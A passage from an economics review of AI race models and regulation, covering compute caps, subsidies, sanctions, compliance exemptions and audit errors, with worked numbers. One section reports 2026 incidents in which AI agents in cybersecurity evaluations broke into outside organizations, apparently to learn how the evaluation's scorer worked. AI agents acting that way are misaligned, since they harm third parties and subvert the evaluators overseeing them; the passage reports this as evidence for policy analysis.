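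*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of catastrophe, however severe, would not by itself deter every developer. In its model, the winner takes nearly the whole prize and a catastrophe harms all players equally. A player deciding whether to move first compares moving with letting a rival move. The harm is the same in both cases, so its size does not affect the decision. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because in their model a firm that holds back can lead its rival to hold back too, which lowers the danger. Whether fear of catastrophe restrains a developer therefore depends on whether it thinks its own restraint would change what others do.

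### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, on top of payments of 0.6 to 2.4 points per round.

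The winner risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round on.

The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, with a negligible standardised difference of −0.03. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it did not. In the 10 per cent group, which was added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a small to moderate difference from the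 other groups of about a third of a standard deviation.

The findings about rivalry come from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that people tended to match their opponents' choices. In the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In the preregistered form of regression, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.057$).

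The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first choice ($p = 0.113$). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. It is safer to conclude that people respond to what their rivals do than that falling behind makes them reckless.

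Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that every participant faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. A setback cost the winner its earnings but harmed nobody else, so the experiment included the contest in Gan's model but not the hazard externality. No group played under a common limit, though the researchers list coordinated slowdowns among the measures that future experiments should test.

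## Does a compute cap make developers more careful or less?

Under a compute cap, a developer still decides how much of its compute goes to safety. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and spends 80 on getting ahead of its rivals and 20 on making its models safe. Under a cap of 60, it could cut both in proportion, to 48 and 12. If it fears losing its lead, it might instead spend 58 on getting ahead and only 2 on safety. It would then reach the next model later than it would have without the cap, but that model could well be more dangerous.

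A cap therefore changes both how much developers do and how carefully they do it, whereas the two-developer example allowed only the first.

### Few firms or many

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to build AGI first. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm no matter which one causes it. The firms choose only once, so they can't react to one another during the race.

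In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI, and extra resources make its arrival safer. Above that number, they expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway, and extra resources make its arrival more dangerous. A cap has the opposite effects, so it always delays AGI, but it raises the risk on arrival when there are few firms and lowers it when there are many.

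In UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the paper, Dziuda explains that firms race towards something they expect to hurt them because dropping out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival. Two of the paper's authors work at Harris, a public policy school.

### A small race with a cap

A much simpler race, with made-up numbers, has the same kind of turning point. Each lab has 100 units of compute and spends a share $a$ of them on speed and the rest on safety. Each unit spent on speed adds 0.005 to the yearly rate at which the lab reaches AGI. If the lab gets there first, the chance of disaster equals its $a$. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every lab 1. Lab $i$ can then expect

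$$U_i = \frac{R\left[a_i(1-a_i) - \sum_j a_j^2\right]}{R\sum_j a_j + r}$$

where $R$ is the rate at which a lab would reach AGI if it spent everything on speed (0.5 a year here) and $r$ is the discount rate, set at 5 per cent a year.

A lab that speeds up is more likely to win, but its system becomes more dangerous. It also gives up some of what it could expect if the race went on, which is $U$. Its best choice works out as

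$$a = \frac{1-U}{4}$$

If the race is worth nothing to the lab, the lab spends 25 per cent of its compute on speed. It is more careful if it expects to gain from the race, because it then has more to lose by ending the race with a dangerous system, and less careful if it expects the race to leave it worse off.

A cap delays both the prize and the disaster, so it moves $U$ closer to zero and the share spent on speed closer to 25 per cent. That share rises if there are few labs and falls if there are many. The table shows what happens when a cap cuts each lab's compute from 100 units to 50.

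| Number of labs | Units spent on speed, per lab | Units spent on safety, per lab | Risk of disaster when AGI arrives | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 → 8.7 | 85.5 → 41.3 | 14.5% → 17.4% | 14 → 23 years |
| 2 | 21.4 → 11.0 | 78.6 → 39.0 | 21.4% → 22.1% | 4.7 → 9.0 years |
| 3 | 25.0 → 12.5 | 75.0 → 37.5 | 25.0% → 25.0% | 2.7 → 5.3 years |
| 5 | 28.2 → 14.0 | 71.8 → 36.0 | 28.2% → 28.0% | 1.4 → 2.9 years |

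Safety spending falls in every row of the table, including the last, where the cap makes labs slightly more careful. Real labs spend a far smaller share on safety than the labs in the table, so only the direction of each change is meaningful, not its size.

Whether the cap is worthwhile with two labs depends on how far ahead the regulator looks. The cap lowers the chance of a disaster within ten years from 19 to 15 per cent, because AGI is less likely to have arrived by then, but it raises the chance that a disaster ever happens from 21.4 to 22.1 per cent. A regulator who expects to use the extra years well, for example because outside researchers will learn more about safety, should probably accept that small increase. If nothing useful would happen in those years, the cap delays AGI but makes an eventual disaster slightly more likely.

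The turning point is at three labs only because each lab's loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize. In general, it is at $2 + V/D$ labs, where $V$ is the value of the prize and $D$ is each lab's loss from a disaster. If labs think they would lose only a quarter of the prize's value in a disaster, the turning point is at six. To tell which side of the turning point an industry is on, a regulator would therefore need to know how its labs weigh a disaster against winning the prize, and the labs have good reason to misreport that.

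### Mergers, promises and a public lab

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk of doom on arrival. The small race behaves the same way. The risk is 14.5 per cent with one lab that has 100 units, 22.1 per cent with two labs that have 50 each, and 27.3 per cent with five labs that have 20 each. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. This approach is almost the opposite of a compute cap, and it would also give up some benefits of competition, such as lower prices, which the small race doesn't include.

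A lab can sometimes gain by committing to go slower. Suppose one of two uncapped labs in the small race commits to spending 17 per cent on speed instead of 21.4. Its rival then lowers its own share to 20.2 per cent, and the risk on arrival falls from 21.4 to 18.7 per cent. The committed lab's expected payoff rises from 0.146 to 0.152. Its rival's rises much more, from 0.146 to 0.194, so each lab would rather the other made the commitment.

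The paper also suggests a cautious public project. According to UChicago Harris, a government lab that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Only the first effect appears in the small race. If a public lab with 100 units joins the two private ones and spends 10 per cent on speed, the average risk on arrival falls to 20.3 per cent, but the private labs raise the share they spend on speed to 22.6 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that public entry can improve welfare in some environments.

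### When does dearer compute make AI safer?

In the small race, a lab that halves its spending on both speed and safety is exactly as dangerous as before. In practice, it could become safer or more dangerous, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager had already worked on this in 2023, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Their developers buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and in the main version any developer can cause the disaster. The odds that developer $i$ does not cause one are

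$$s_i = A\,X_{s,i}^{\alpha}\,p_i^{-\theta}, \qquad p_i = B\,X_{p,i}^{\beta}$$

where $X_{s,i}$ and $X_{p,i}$ are the compute it spends on safety and performance, and $p_i$ is its performance. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, and $A$ and $B$ are constants.

When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. If a developer with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1) halves both kinds of spending, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, those odds are multiplied by $0.5^{\,0.5(1-\theta)}$.

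| How fast safety gets harder ($\theta$) | Chance of avoiding disaster after halving both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 93% |

When $\theta$ is 0, a more capable model is no harder to make safe, so the developer does less safety work and gains no safety from having a weaker model. When $\theta$ is 2, the weaker model is so much easier to control that half the safety work is more than enough. A cap that held identical developers to the same total would have the same effect as the higher price, because the developers would divide that total in the same way.

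People who disagree about caps may therefore be disagreeing about $\theta$. Someone who thinks each generation of models will be much harder to control than the last should expect a cap to help, even if safety teams lose compute. Someone who thinks safety depends mainly on doing enough work should worry about that loss. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely. They tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, so the claims describe patterns in those results and are not proven theorems.

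Their model leaves out two things that matter for a cap. Performance determines who wins but not how soon AGI arrives, so delay has no value of its own. Firms also can't enter or leave the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues made arrival time and the number of firms central to their model, and so found that the effect of extra resources can change sign as the market grows. Gan let safety knowledge build up month by month, so that delay itself can make later AI models safer.

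### Paying for compute or paying for safety

Jensen and colleagues also study the effect of giving one developer cheaper compute, which they call a subsidy and which the developer can use for either speed or safety. A very large subsidy makes a disaster almost impossible, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse, because the developers stay close enough to keep racing and now have more compute to race with.

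Giving the discount to the more careful developer doesn't reliably help either. Its rival may cut back on safety to keep up, and the careful developer's own safety spending may not make up for that. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the discount should go to the careful developer when its rival believes that safety is trivially easy, but it can do harm when their beliefs differ less.

A subsidy only for safety work makes safety cheaper relative to speed. In a summary of the 2023 model, quevivasbien suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a simple change in the price of compute. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the regulator has to pay for them.

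That paper models a company that sells other businesses access to its AI. Those businesses bear costs when the AI is unsafe and will pay more for a safer model. More competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. So competition among the buyers of AI may improve safety even if competition among its developers reduces it.

### What should the cap cover?

A cap on individual training runs limits how much compute a lab can use to train one model. It doesn't reduce the lab's total compute, so safety work doesn't have to shrink. A lab that planned a run of 40 units but may use only 20 has 20 units left over. It could use them for safety work, but also for experiments that make its smaller runs more effective, or for serving customers.

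Under a cap on all compute, a lab with Gan's usual split (50 per cent for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers) could lose a quarter of its compute, take it all from customers and develop capabilities as fast as before. If it lost half and cut everything in proportion, development in Gan's model would lengthen only from 18 to 22.1 months, because research speed grows with the square root of compute and the compute itself keeps growing.

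The effect of such a cap on safety research depends heavily on whether safety learning is driven by the share of compute that goes to safety or by the amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that only the share matters in Gan's framework. A proportional cut therefore doesn't slow safety learning. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, halving safety compute does reduce the safety it produces. The truth is surely somewhere in between, since some safety work needs large experiments and some mostly needs people to think.

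A cap on all research compute, including safety research, may be the worst design for safety. Under such a cap, a lab can't move compute from serving customers into research, so every unit for safety must come from capability work. With a cap of 30 units, a lab that kept its 5 units of safety research would have 25 for capability. A lab worried about its rivals could raise that to 30 by dropping safety research altogether.

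Exempting safety work removes that temptation. If the regulator caps capability research at 25 units instead of 50, the lab can move the other 25 into safety, which would make safety learning about 72 per cent faster in Gan's model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* shows that extra safety work could help even without a slowdown. In its main scenario, a single lab moves compute from serving customers to safety work, mostly early on, and customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the dangerous period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent with capability research unchanged. But that lab has no rivals, and the racing labs in Gan's model sped up in response to a safety requirement, so an exemption works best together with a limit on speed.

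The Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, has proposed a version of pacing. Once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources from the risky work into safety or serving users.

Exempting safety work from the cap means somebody has to decide what counts as safety work, which is the kind of problem a uniform cap was meant to avoid. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult, because companies know more about their own research than regulators do and most projects probably mix safety with capability. Its simplest proposal would avoid this decision by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, but that would also stop their safety research.

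The AI Futures Project's next proposal reserves at least 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish. A company that labelled capability research as safety work would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make those experiments less useful. The project therefore suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little damage if all of it went to capability work, and raising it once the system seems to be producing real safety progress.

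Even honest safety work can speed up capability progress. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 per cent spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent on capability research. The plan leaves only 5 per cent for capability research, so on that assumption the exempt safety work would double the effective amount of capability research.

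## Do developers who already meet safety standards change the verdict?

A common objection to a general slowdown is that it holds back developers who are already safe. Most of the planner models don't include both safe and unsafe developers, so they can't show how much weight this objection deserves. Pinter assumes identical firms, as Gan does in his study of racing. Acemoglu and Lensman let harm vary by sector but not by developer. The two-developer example includes a careful developer, and a few changes to it show when the objection matters.

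### As more developers comply

Suppose there are many developers of equal size, and a fraction $s$ of them are compliant and do no harm. The rest do 8 units of harm per unit of activity, and every developer has the same benefit curve as before, $10x - x^2/2$. The formula for the share of the attainable gain then becomes very simple:

$$\text{share} = \frac{[8(1-s)]^2}{64(1-s)} = 1 - s$$

If three quarters of developers comply, the best common cap achieves a quarter of the welfare gain from ideal targeting. The best common cap is $2 + 8s$, so it loosens as the share of developers who comply, $s$, rises. The table gives average welfare per developer.

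| Compliant developers | Best common cap | Welfare with no regulation | Welfare under best cap | Welfare under ideal targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −30 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | −10 | 8 | 14 |
| 50% | 6 | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| 75% | 8 | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 42 | 42.3 | 45.2 |

The best cap still brings some gain as long as one developer is careless, because a small cut reduces a compliant developer's benefit very little. A compliant developer that gives up the last of its 10 units loses 0.5, or 1 per cent of its benefit. With nine compliant developers and one careless one, a cap of 9.2 reduces the ten developers' combined benefit by 3.2 and prevents 6.4 of harm.

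Under a full halt, each compliant developer loses its whole benefit of 50. Average welfare is then zero, compared with $50 - 80(1-s)$ if the regulator does nothing, so a halt is better only if fewer than 37.5 per cent of developers comply.

When more developers already comply, it is also easier to set a cap too strictly. A cap raises welfare only if it cuts activity by less than twice the cut that would maximise welfare. A cap of 6 is best when half of developers comply, but when 90 per cent do, it lowers average welfare from 42 to 37.2.

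These results depend on how much harm the careless developers do. If they do $H$ of harm per unit, a halt is better than doing nothing whenever the compliant share of developers, $s$, is below $1 - 5/H$. That cutoff is 75 per cent when $H$ is 20 and 95 per cent when $H$ is 100. In the second case, a full halt is the best common cap unless more than 90 per cent of developers comply.

### When the compliant developer is larger

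Suppose there are again two developers, but the compliant one has more good uses for compute than before, so its benefit is $14x - x^2/2$. Without regulation, it runs at 14 and gains 98. The careless developer still runs at 10 and contributes −30, so the total is 68.

No cap now raises welfare. A cap of 8 cuts the careless developer from 10 units to 8, which raises welfare by 14, but it also takes 6 units from the compliant developer, which lowers welfare by 18. Welfare falls from 68 to 64, and no other cap that binds both developers does better. A flat tax of 4 takes 4 units from each developer and raises welfare to 84.

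The ranking reverses if the careless developer is the one with the larger benefit curve.

| Larger developer | No regulation | Common cap of 8 | Flat tax of 4 | Ideal targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 68 | 64 | 84 | 100 |
| Careless | 36 | 64 | 52 | 68 |

The cap gives 64 in both rows, while the tax gives 84 in one and 52 in the other. A regulator who doesn't know which row she is in does better on average with the tax if the rows are equally likely, but the cap has a better worst case. *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (2026) proves more generally that a ceiling is the best rule for a regulator who knows the average harm but not how it relates to the amount each party uses, and who wants the best possible worst-case outcome.

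She could also order both developers to cut their past compute use by the same percentage. When the compliant developer is larger, a cut of about 27 per cent raises welfare from 68 to 79, which is much better than a cap in units but not as good as the tax. A percentage cut would reward developers who had used a lot of compute before the rule began, and would give any who expected the rule a reason to use more beforehand.

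It is hard to say which row is closer to the AI industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which suggests that the compliant developers are large. It also warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. If so, the compliant developers could become the smaller ones over time.

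### A reason to comply

So far, each developer has been either permanently careless or permanently compliant. We now assume that a careless developer can remove all its harm by paying a fixed cost $K$ for safety work, and we return to the original benefit curve for both types of developer.

A common cap of 6 gives a developer no reason to pay the compliance cost $K$, because it may run at 6 whether or not it complies. If the limit instead exempts compliant developers, a developer that pays $K$ can go back to running at 10.

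| Rule | What a careless developer keeps | What it keeps if it complies | It complies if $K$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cap of 6 | 42 | 42 − $K$ | Never complies |
| Cap of 6, with exemption | 42 | 50 − $K$ | 8 |
| Limit of 2, with exemption | 18 | 50 − $K$ | 32 |
| Pigouvian tax of 8 per unit on careless activity | 2 | 50 − $K$ | 48 |
| Ban, with exemption | 0 | 50 − $K$ | 50 |

Complying is better for society when $K$ is below 48, because a careless developer held to its ideal level of 2 units contributes 2 to welfare and a compliant one contributes $50 - K$. The Pigouvian tax produces the same cutoff because the developer pays for the harm it still does. Under the limit of 2, a careless developer pays nothing for the 16 units of harm it does, so it has too little reason to comply. If $K$ is 40, for example, it stays careless and contributes 2, when it could have contributed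 10 by complying.

A ban with an exemption, which is in effect a licence, comes close to the ideal. It wrongly makes a developer comply only if $K$ is between 48 and 50, and it shuts down a developer that can't afford to comply, which loses 2 units of welfare. It is therefore a much less damaging mistake than a lenient limit, as long as the licensed developers are harmless.

If the tax is due only when harm occurs, the private beliefs about risk that Guerreiro and colleagues warn about can affect whether a developer complies. A developer that thinks the danger is a quarter of what the regulator thinks would expect to pay 2 per unit instead of 8, and would comply only if $K$ were below 18. A charge on each unit of careless activity, due whether or not harm occurs, avoids this problem.

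A common cap can lead a compliant developer to stop complying. Suppose the safety work costs $K = 8$ and customers will pay 1 more per unit for a safe product. Without a cap, a safe developer sells 11 units and gains 10.5 from being safe, so it pays for the safety work. Under a cap of 6, it would gain only 6, so it stops. If it had kept complying, welfare would have risen from 22.5 to 34. Instead, with two careless developers each selling 6 units, welfare falls to −12.

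### When customers pay for safety

That last example assumed that customers reward safety. Nikita Tsoy examines when they do in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where businesses buy access to an AI company's model and bear the cost of its errors. Suppose they are competing travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the AI company and the agencies can pay for more safety training, and each agency aims for a total safety level of

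$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Here $b$ is the cost of the errors that training can remove, $\beta$ is how quickly those errors shrink with more training data, $\lambda$ is the price of the data, and $A$ is how much an agency's profit falls when its costs rise.

Competition makes $A$ larger than it would be for the industry as a whole. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Part of its gain comes from their lost profits, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. With illustrative values (five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes, and $\beta = 1$), the formulas give a safety level about 53 per cent above the one that maximises joint profits. This is about 3 per cent below the level that is best for firms and consumers together, before counting direct harm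 to consumers from accidents.

The AI company has the opposite problem, because it pays for safety before negotiating its fees and so receives only part of what its work is worth to the agencies. If it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, it could invest as little as a quarter of the efficient amount. The agencies make up the difference with their own training, so the chatbots are no less safe, but each agency pays separately for work that the AI company could have done once for all of them. Tsoy finds that a moderate safety requirement for the AI company always helps in this situation.

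Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard changes nothing if the agencies already meet it. A cap on activity, by contrast, would restrain them however safe they were. A higher minimum does raise safety, but it lowers profits, and if it is strict enough, agencies may give up the chatbot or the AI company may leave the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* concludes instead that a weak minimum can leave safety lower than no minimum would. Tsoy attributes the difference to that paper's simpler costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining.

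He assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risk. His model fits errors that hurt the business using the AI, which then has good reason to pay for fewer of them. It fits much less well when someone else is hurt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of intimate images that AI generates of people without their consent. The victims are not the customers. A catastrophe would be an extreme case of this, and customers' demand for safety would reflect only a small part of the harm.

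### Sanctions, rewards and promises

In a series of models by The Anh Han and several co-authors, sanctions on every developer that takes risks can also do harm. The basic version is in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), *To regulate or not*. Two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a higher speed, $v$, but with probability $p$ it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

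When the prize is much larger than the income along the way, the developers as a group do better by being safe if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

because two unsafe developers win prizes $v$ times as fast but keep only a fraction $1 - p$ of them. What developers actually do is a separate matter. The model has a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, and a safe developer wins only half, and only against another safe one. As a result, safety spreads only if

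$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, these cutoffs are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers act safely without regulation. Between the two, they take risks although all would be better off if nobody did. Below 33 per cent, taking risks is better for them as a group, and Han and his co-authors call sanctions in this range over-regulation. But in long races, where the income along the way matters more than the prize, they find that developers are sometimes more cautious than is good for them.

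*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can slow down unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them, but also slow themselves down by doing so. Sanctions work well when risk is in the middle range. If they slow the rival a lot and the sanctioning developer only a little, they also suppress risk-taking when risk is low. For example, a safe developer that can cut an unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 while slowing itself only from 1 to 0.7 wins the race, so sanctions spread even where the risk is small.

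Rewards that speed up safe developers don't have this side effect, but they are usually weaker than sanctions in the middle range because a safe developer can accept help from others and give none. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and sanctions when it is clearly high.

A third option is to punish developers that break a safety agreement but not those that never signed one. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers that may agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement holds only if both accept it. When the risk is low, most developers decline to sign and go fast. In the lower part of the middle range, most sign, keep the agreement and punish signers that break it. At higher risks, they tend to be safe without an agreement. The regulator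 doesn't need to estimate the risk, because developers decide for themselves whether to sign. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. If punishing others is a heavy burden on the developer that does it, some developers sign and then cheat.

This is an attractive result, but it depends on who bears the disaster. In the basic model, only the risk-taker does. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the other racers share the loss, and their conclusions held. Neither version includes the public. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders $E$ and the prize is worth $B$. Adding that cost to the comparison lowers the first cutoff to

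$$p > \frac{1 - 1/v}{1 + E/B}$$

If outsiders lose nine times the value of the prize, society should want safety whenever the risk is above about 3 per cent, rather than 33. Developers ignore the outsiders' loss, so they would still decline to sign a voluntary agreement when the risk is between 3 and 33 per cent, which is the range many people worry about. In that range, regulation that had looked excessive would be worthwhile.

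### Does meeting a standard mean doing little harm?

Everything so far assumes that a compliant developer is harmless and stays compliant. Events in 2026 cast doubt on both.

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework for managing the risks of their most capable models, so both would count as compliant by the usual tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. That resembles the diversion in Pinter's model, where agents pursue a score instead of the task, and he cites the attack as an example of one firm's agents harming another firm. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported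 in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had also disclosed breaches by its own models, during evaluations it had set up wrongly.

We can't tell from these incidents how much harm such developers do on average. A developer without a framework might well do more harm, or disclose less. But both companies were testing their models at the time, and testing is how the compliant firms in the three-firm industry keep everyone safe. A rule that exempts developers because they test thoroughly would have exempted the testing that caused the damage.

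Developers who meet safety standards can also stop meeting them. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that investors, as well as rivals, put pressure on developers not to slow down. People in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment also tended to match their opponents.

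The fraction of compliant developers therefore depends partly on the rules, which can raise or lower it. A permanent exemption after one audit would be a mistake, since the developer could relax afterwards. But a common limit might keep some developers compliant, because they could be careful without competitors overtaking them. The $1 - s$ formula omits both this benefit and the danger that a cap makes safety less profitable.

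Finally, suppose the compliant developer stays compliant but still does some harm. The table again assumes two equal developers, with the careless one doing harm of 8 per unit. It compares the best common cap with a rule that limits the careless developer to 2 units and does not restrict the compliant one.

| Harm per unit from the compliant developer | Gain from best common cap | Gain from exempting the compliant developer | Attainable gain |
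|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 25 | 32 | 34 |
| 4 | 36 | 32 | 40 |
| 6 | 49 | 32 | 50 |

The common cap becomes better than the exemption once the compliant developer's harm reaches about 3.3 per unit. The standard therefore has to remove almost three fifths of the harm before it makes sense to exempt developers who meet it. If it removes only half, a regulator would do better to restrain everyone equally.

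She could also limit harm instead of activity, so that she wouldn't have to decide who counts as compliant. Gan studies a rule of this kind, a ceiling on monthly hazard. The ceiling is the same for every company but restrains a dangerous company much more than a safe one, so in practice it is a targeted rule. In the two-developer example, a ceiling of 16 units of harm each would cut the careless developer to 2 and leave a harmless one at 10, which is the first best. If the compliant developer does 4 units of harm per unit of activity, the same ceiling gains 38 of the attainable 40, more than either rule in the table. But enforcing it would require measuring how much harm each developer is likely to do.

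## What if the regulator cannot tell safe developers from unsafe ones?

Suppose the regulator uses an audit to label developers as careless or compliant, and the audit mislabels a fraction $e$ of each group. As before, half of all developers are compliant and harmless, and the other half are careless and do 8 units of harm per unit of activity.

### How accurate must the labels be?

A regulator who trusts the labels limits every developer labelled careless to 2 units and leaves the others alone. If the label is right, the cut from 10 units to 2 avoids 64 of harm and loses 32 of benefit, for a gain of 32. If it is wrong, the same cut takes 32 of benefit from a compliant developer and avoids nothing. The average gain per developer is

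$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-e)\times 32 - \tfrac{1}{2}e\times 32 = 16(1-2e)$$

The best uniform control, a cap of 6 for everyone, gains 8 per developer and needs no audit. Trusting the labels is therefore better than this cap only if $e$ is below 25 per cent, and is worse than no regulation if $e$ is above 50 per cent.

She can do better by allowing for the audit's mistakes. Developers labelled careless do $8(1-e)$ of harm per unit on average, because some of them are harmless, and developers labelled compliant do $8e$. The best cut for each group equals its average harm, and the gain per developer is half the square of that cut. The two groups are the same size, so the average gain is

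$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{[8(1-e)]^2}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(8e)^2}{2} = 16\left[(1-e)^2 + e^2\right]$$

This is never less than 8, because a regulator who learns nothing from the labels can still set the same cap for everyone.

| Error rate | Limit if labelled careless | Limit if labelled compliant | Gain if she allows for error | Gain if she trusts the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
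| 10% | 2.8 | 9.2 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The difference between the two gains is $32e^2$. A regulator who trusts the labels cuts one group by $8e$ units too much and the other by $8e$ units too little, and the loss grows with the square of the mistake. The loss is small at an error rate of 10 per cent, but at 40 per cent it cancels most of the gain.

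The regulator has to know the audit's error rate to allow for it. If she assumes 10 per cent and the true rate is 40, she gains only 5.4, less than under the uniform cap. If she uses the correct rate, $e$, the audit adds $8(1-2e)^2$ per developer to the gain from the cap, which is 5.1 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 2 at 25 per cent. The audit is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

Real audits may miss careless developers more often than they fail compliant ones, since careless developers have a reason to hide what they do. In this example, wrongly passing a careless developer and wrongly restricting a compliant one are equally bad, so a regulator who trusts the labels does better than the cap as long as the two error rates add up to less than 50 per cent. The regulator would still do slightly better than the cap with an audit that missed 45 per cent of careless developers but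 never failed a compliant one.

The audit has to be much more accurate if careless developers do more harm. Suppose they do $H$ per unit, with $H$ at least 20, so that the best common rule is a full halt. A halt takes 50 of benefit from each compliant developer. If the regulator bans only the developers that fail the audit, a fraction $1-e$ of compliant developers keep that 50, but a fraction $e$ of careless ones carry on and each reduces welfare by $10H - 50$. Trusting the audit is better than a halt only if

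$$e < \frac{5}{H}$$

That is 25 per cent when $H$ is 20 but only 5 per cent when $H$ is 100. In the second case, an audit that is right nine times in ten is useless, because the developers that pass it still cause an average harm of 10 per unit, as much as their first unit of activity is worth. A regulator who allows for error should therefore stop them as well as the developers that fail.

### When developers and the regulator disagree about the danger

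Often nobody knows how harmful a new system is, and auditing the developer won't reveal it. Guerreiro and colleagues study this case. In their model, developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, but the regulator doesn't know how optimistic each one is.

The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to show how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

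An example with made-up numbers shows what goes wrong with taxes in this model. A system is worth 1 to each user in each period. It is either harmless or does 11 of harm to society per user. The regulator thinks these are equally likely, while the developer puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent. Testing the system on a tenth of the population is certain to reveal whether it is harmful, and testing it on a smaller fraction $m$ reveals this with probability $\sqrt{m/0.1}$.

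From the regulator's point of view, each person in the test means an expected loss of $5.5 - 1 = 4.5$. If the test reveals the truth, society can expect to gain 0.5 per head in the second period, because half the time the system turns out to be safe. She therefore wants the $m$ that maximises

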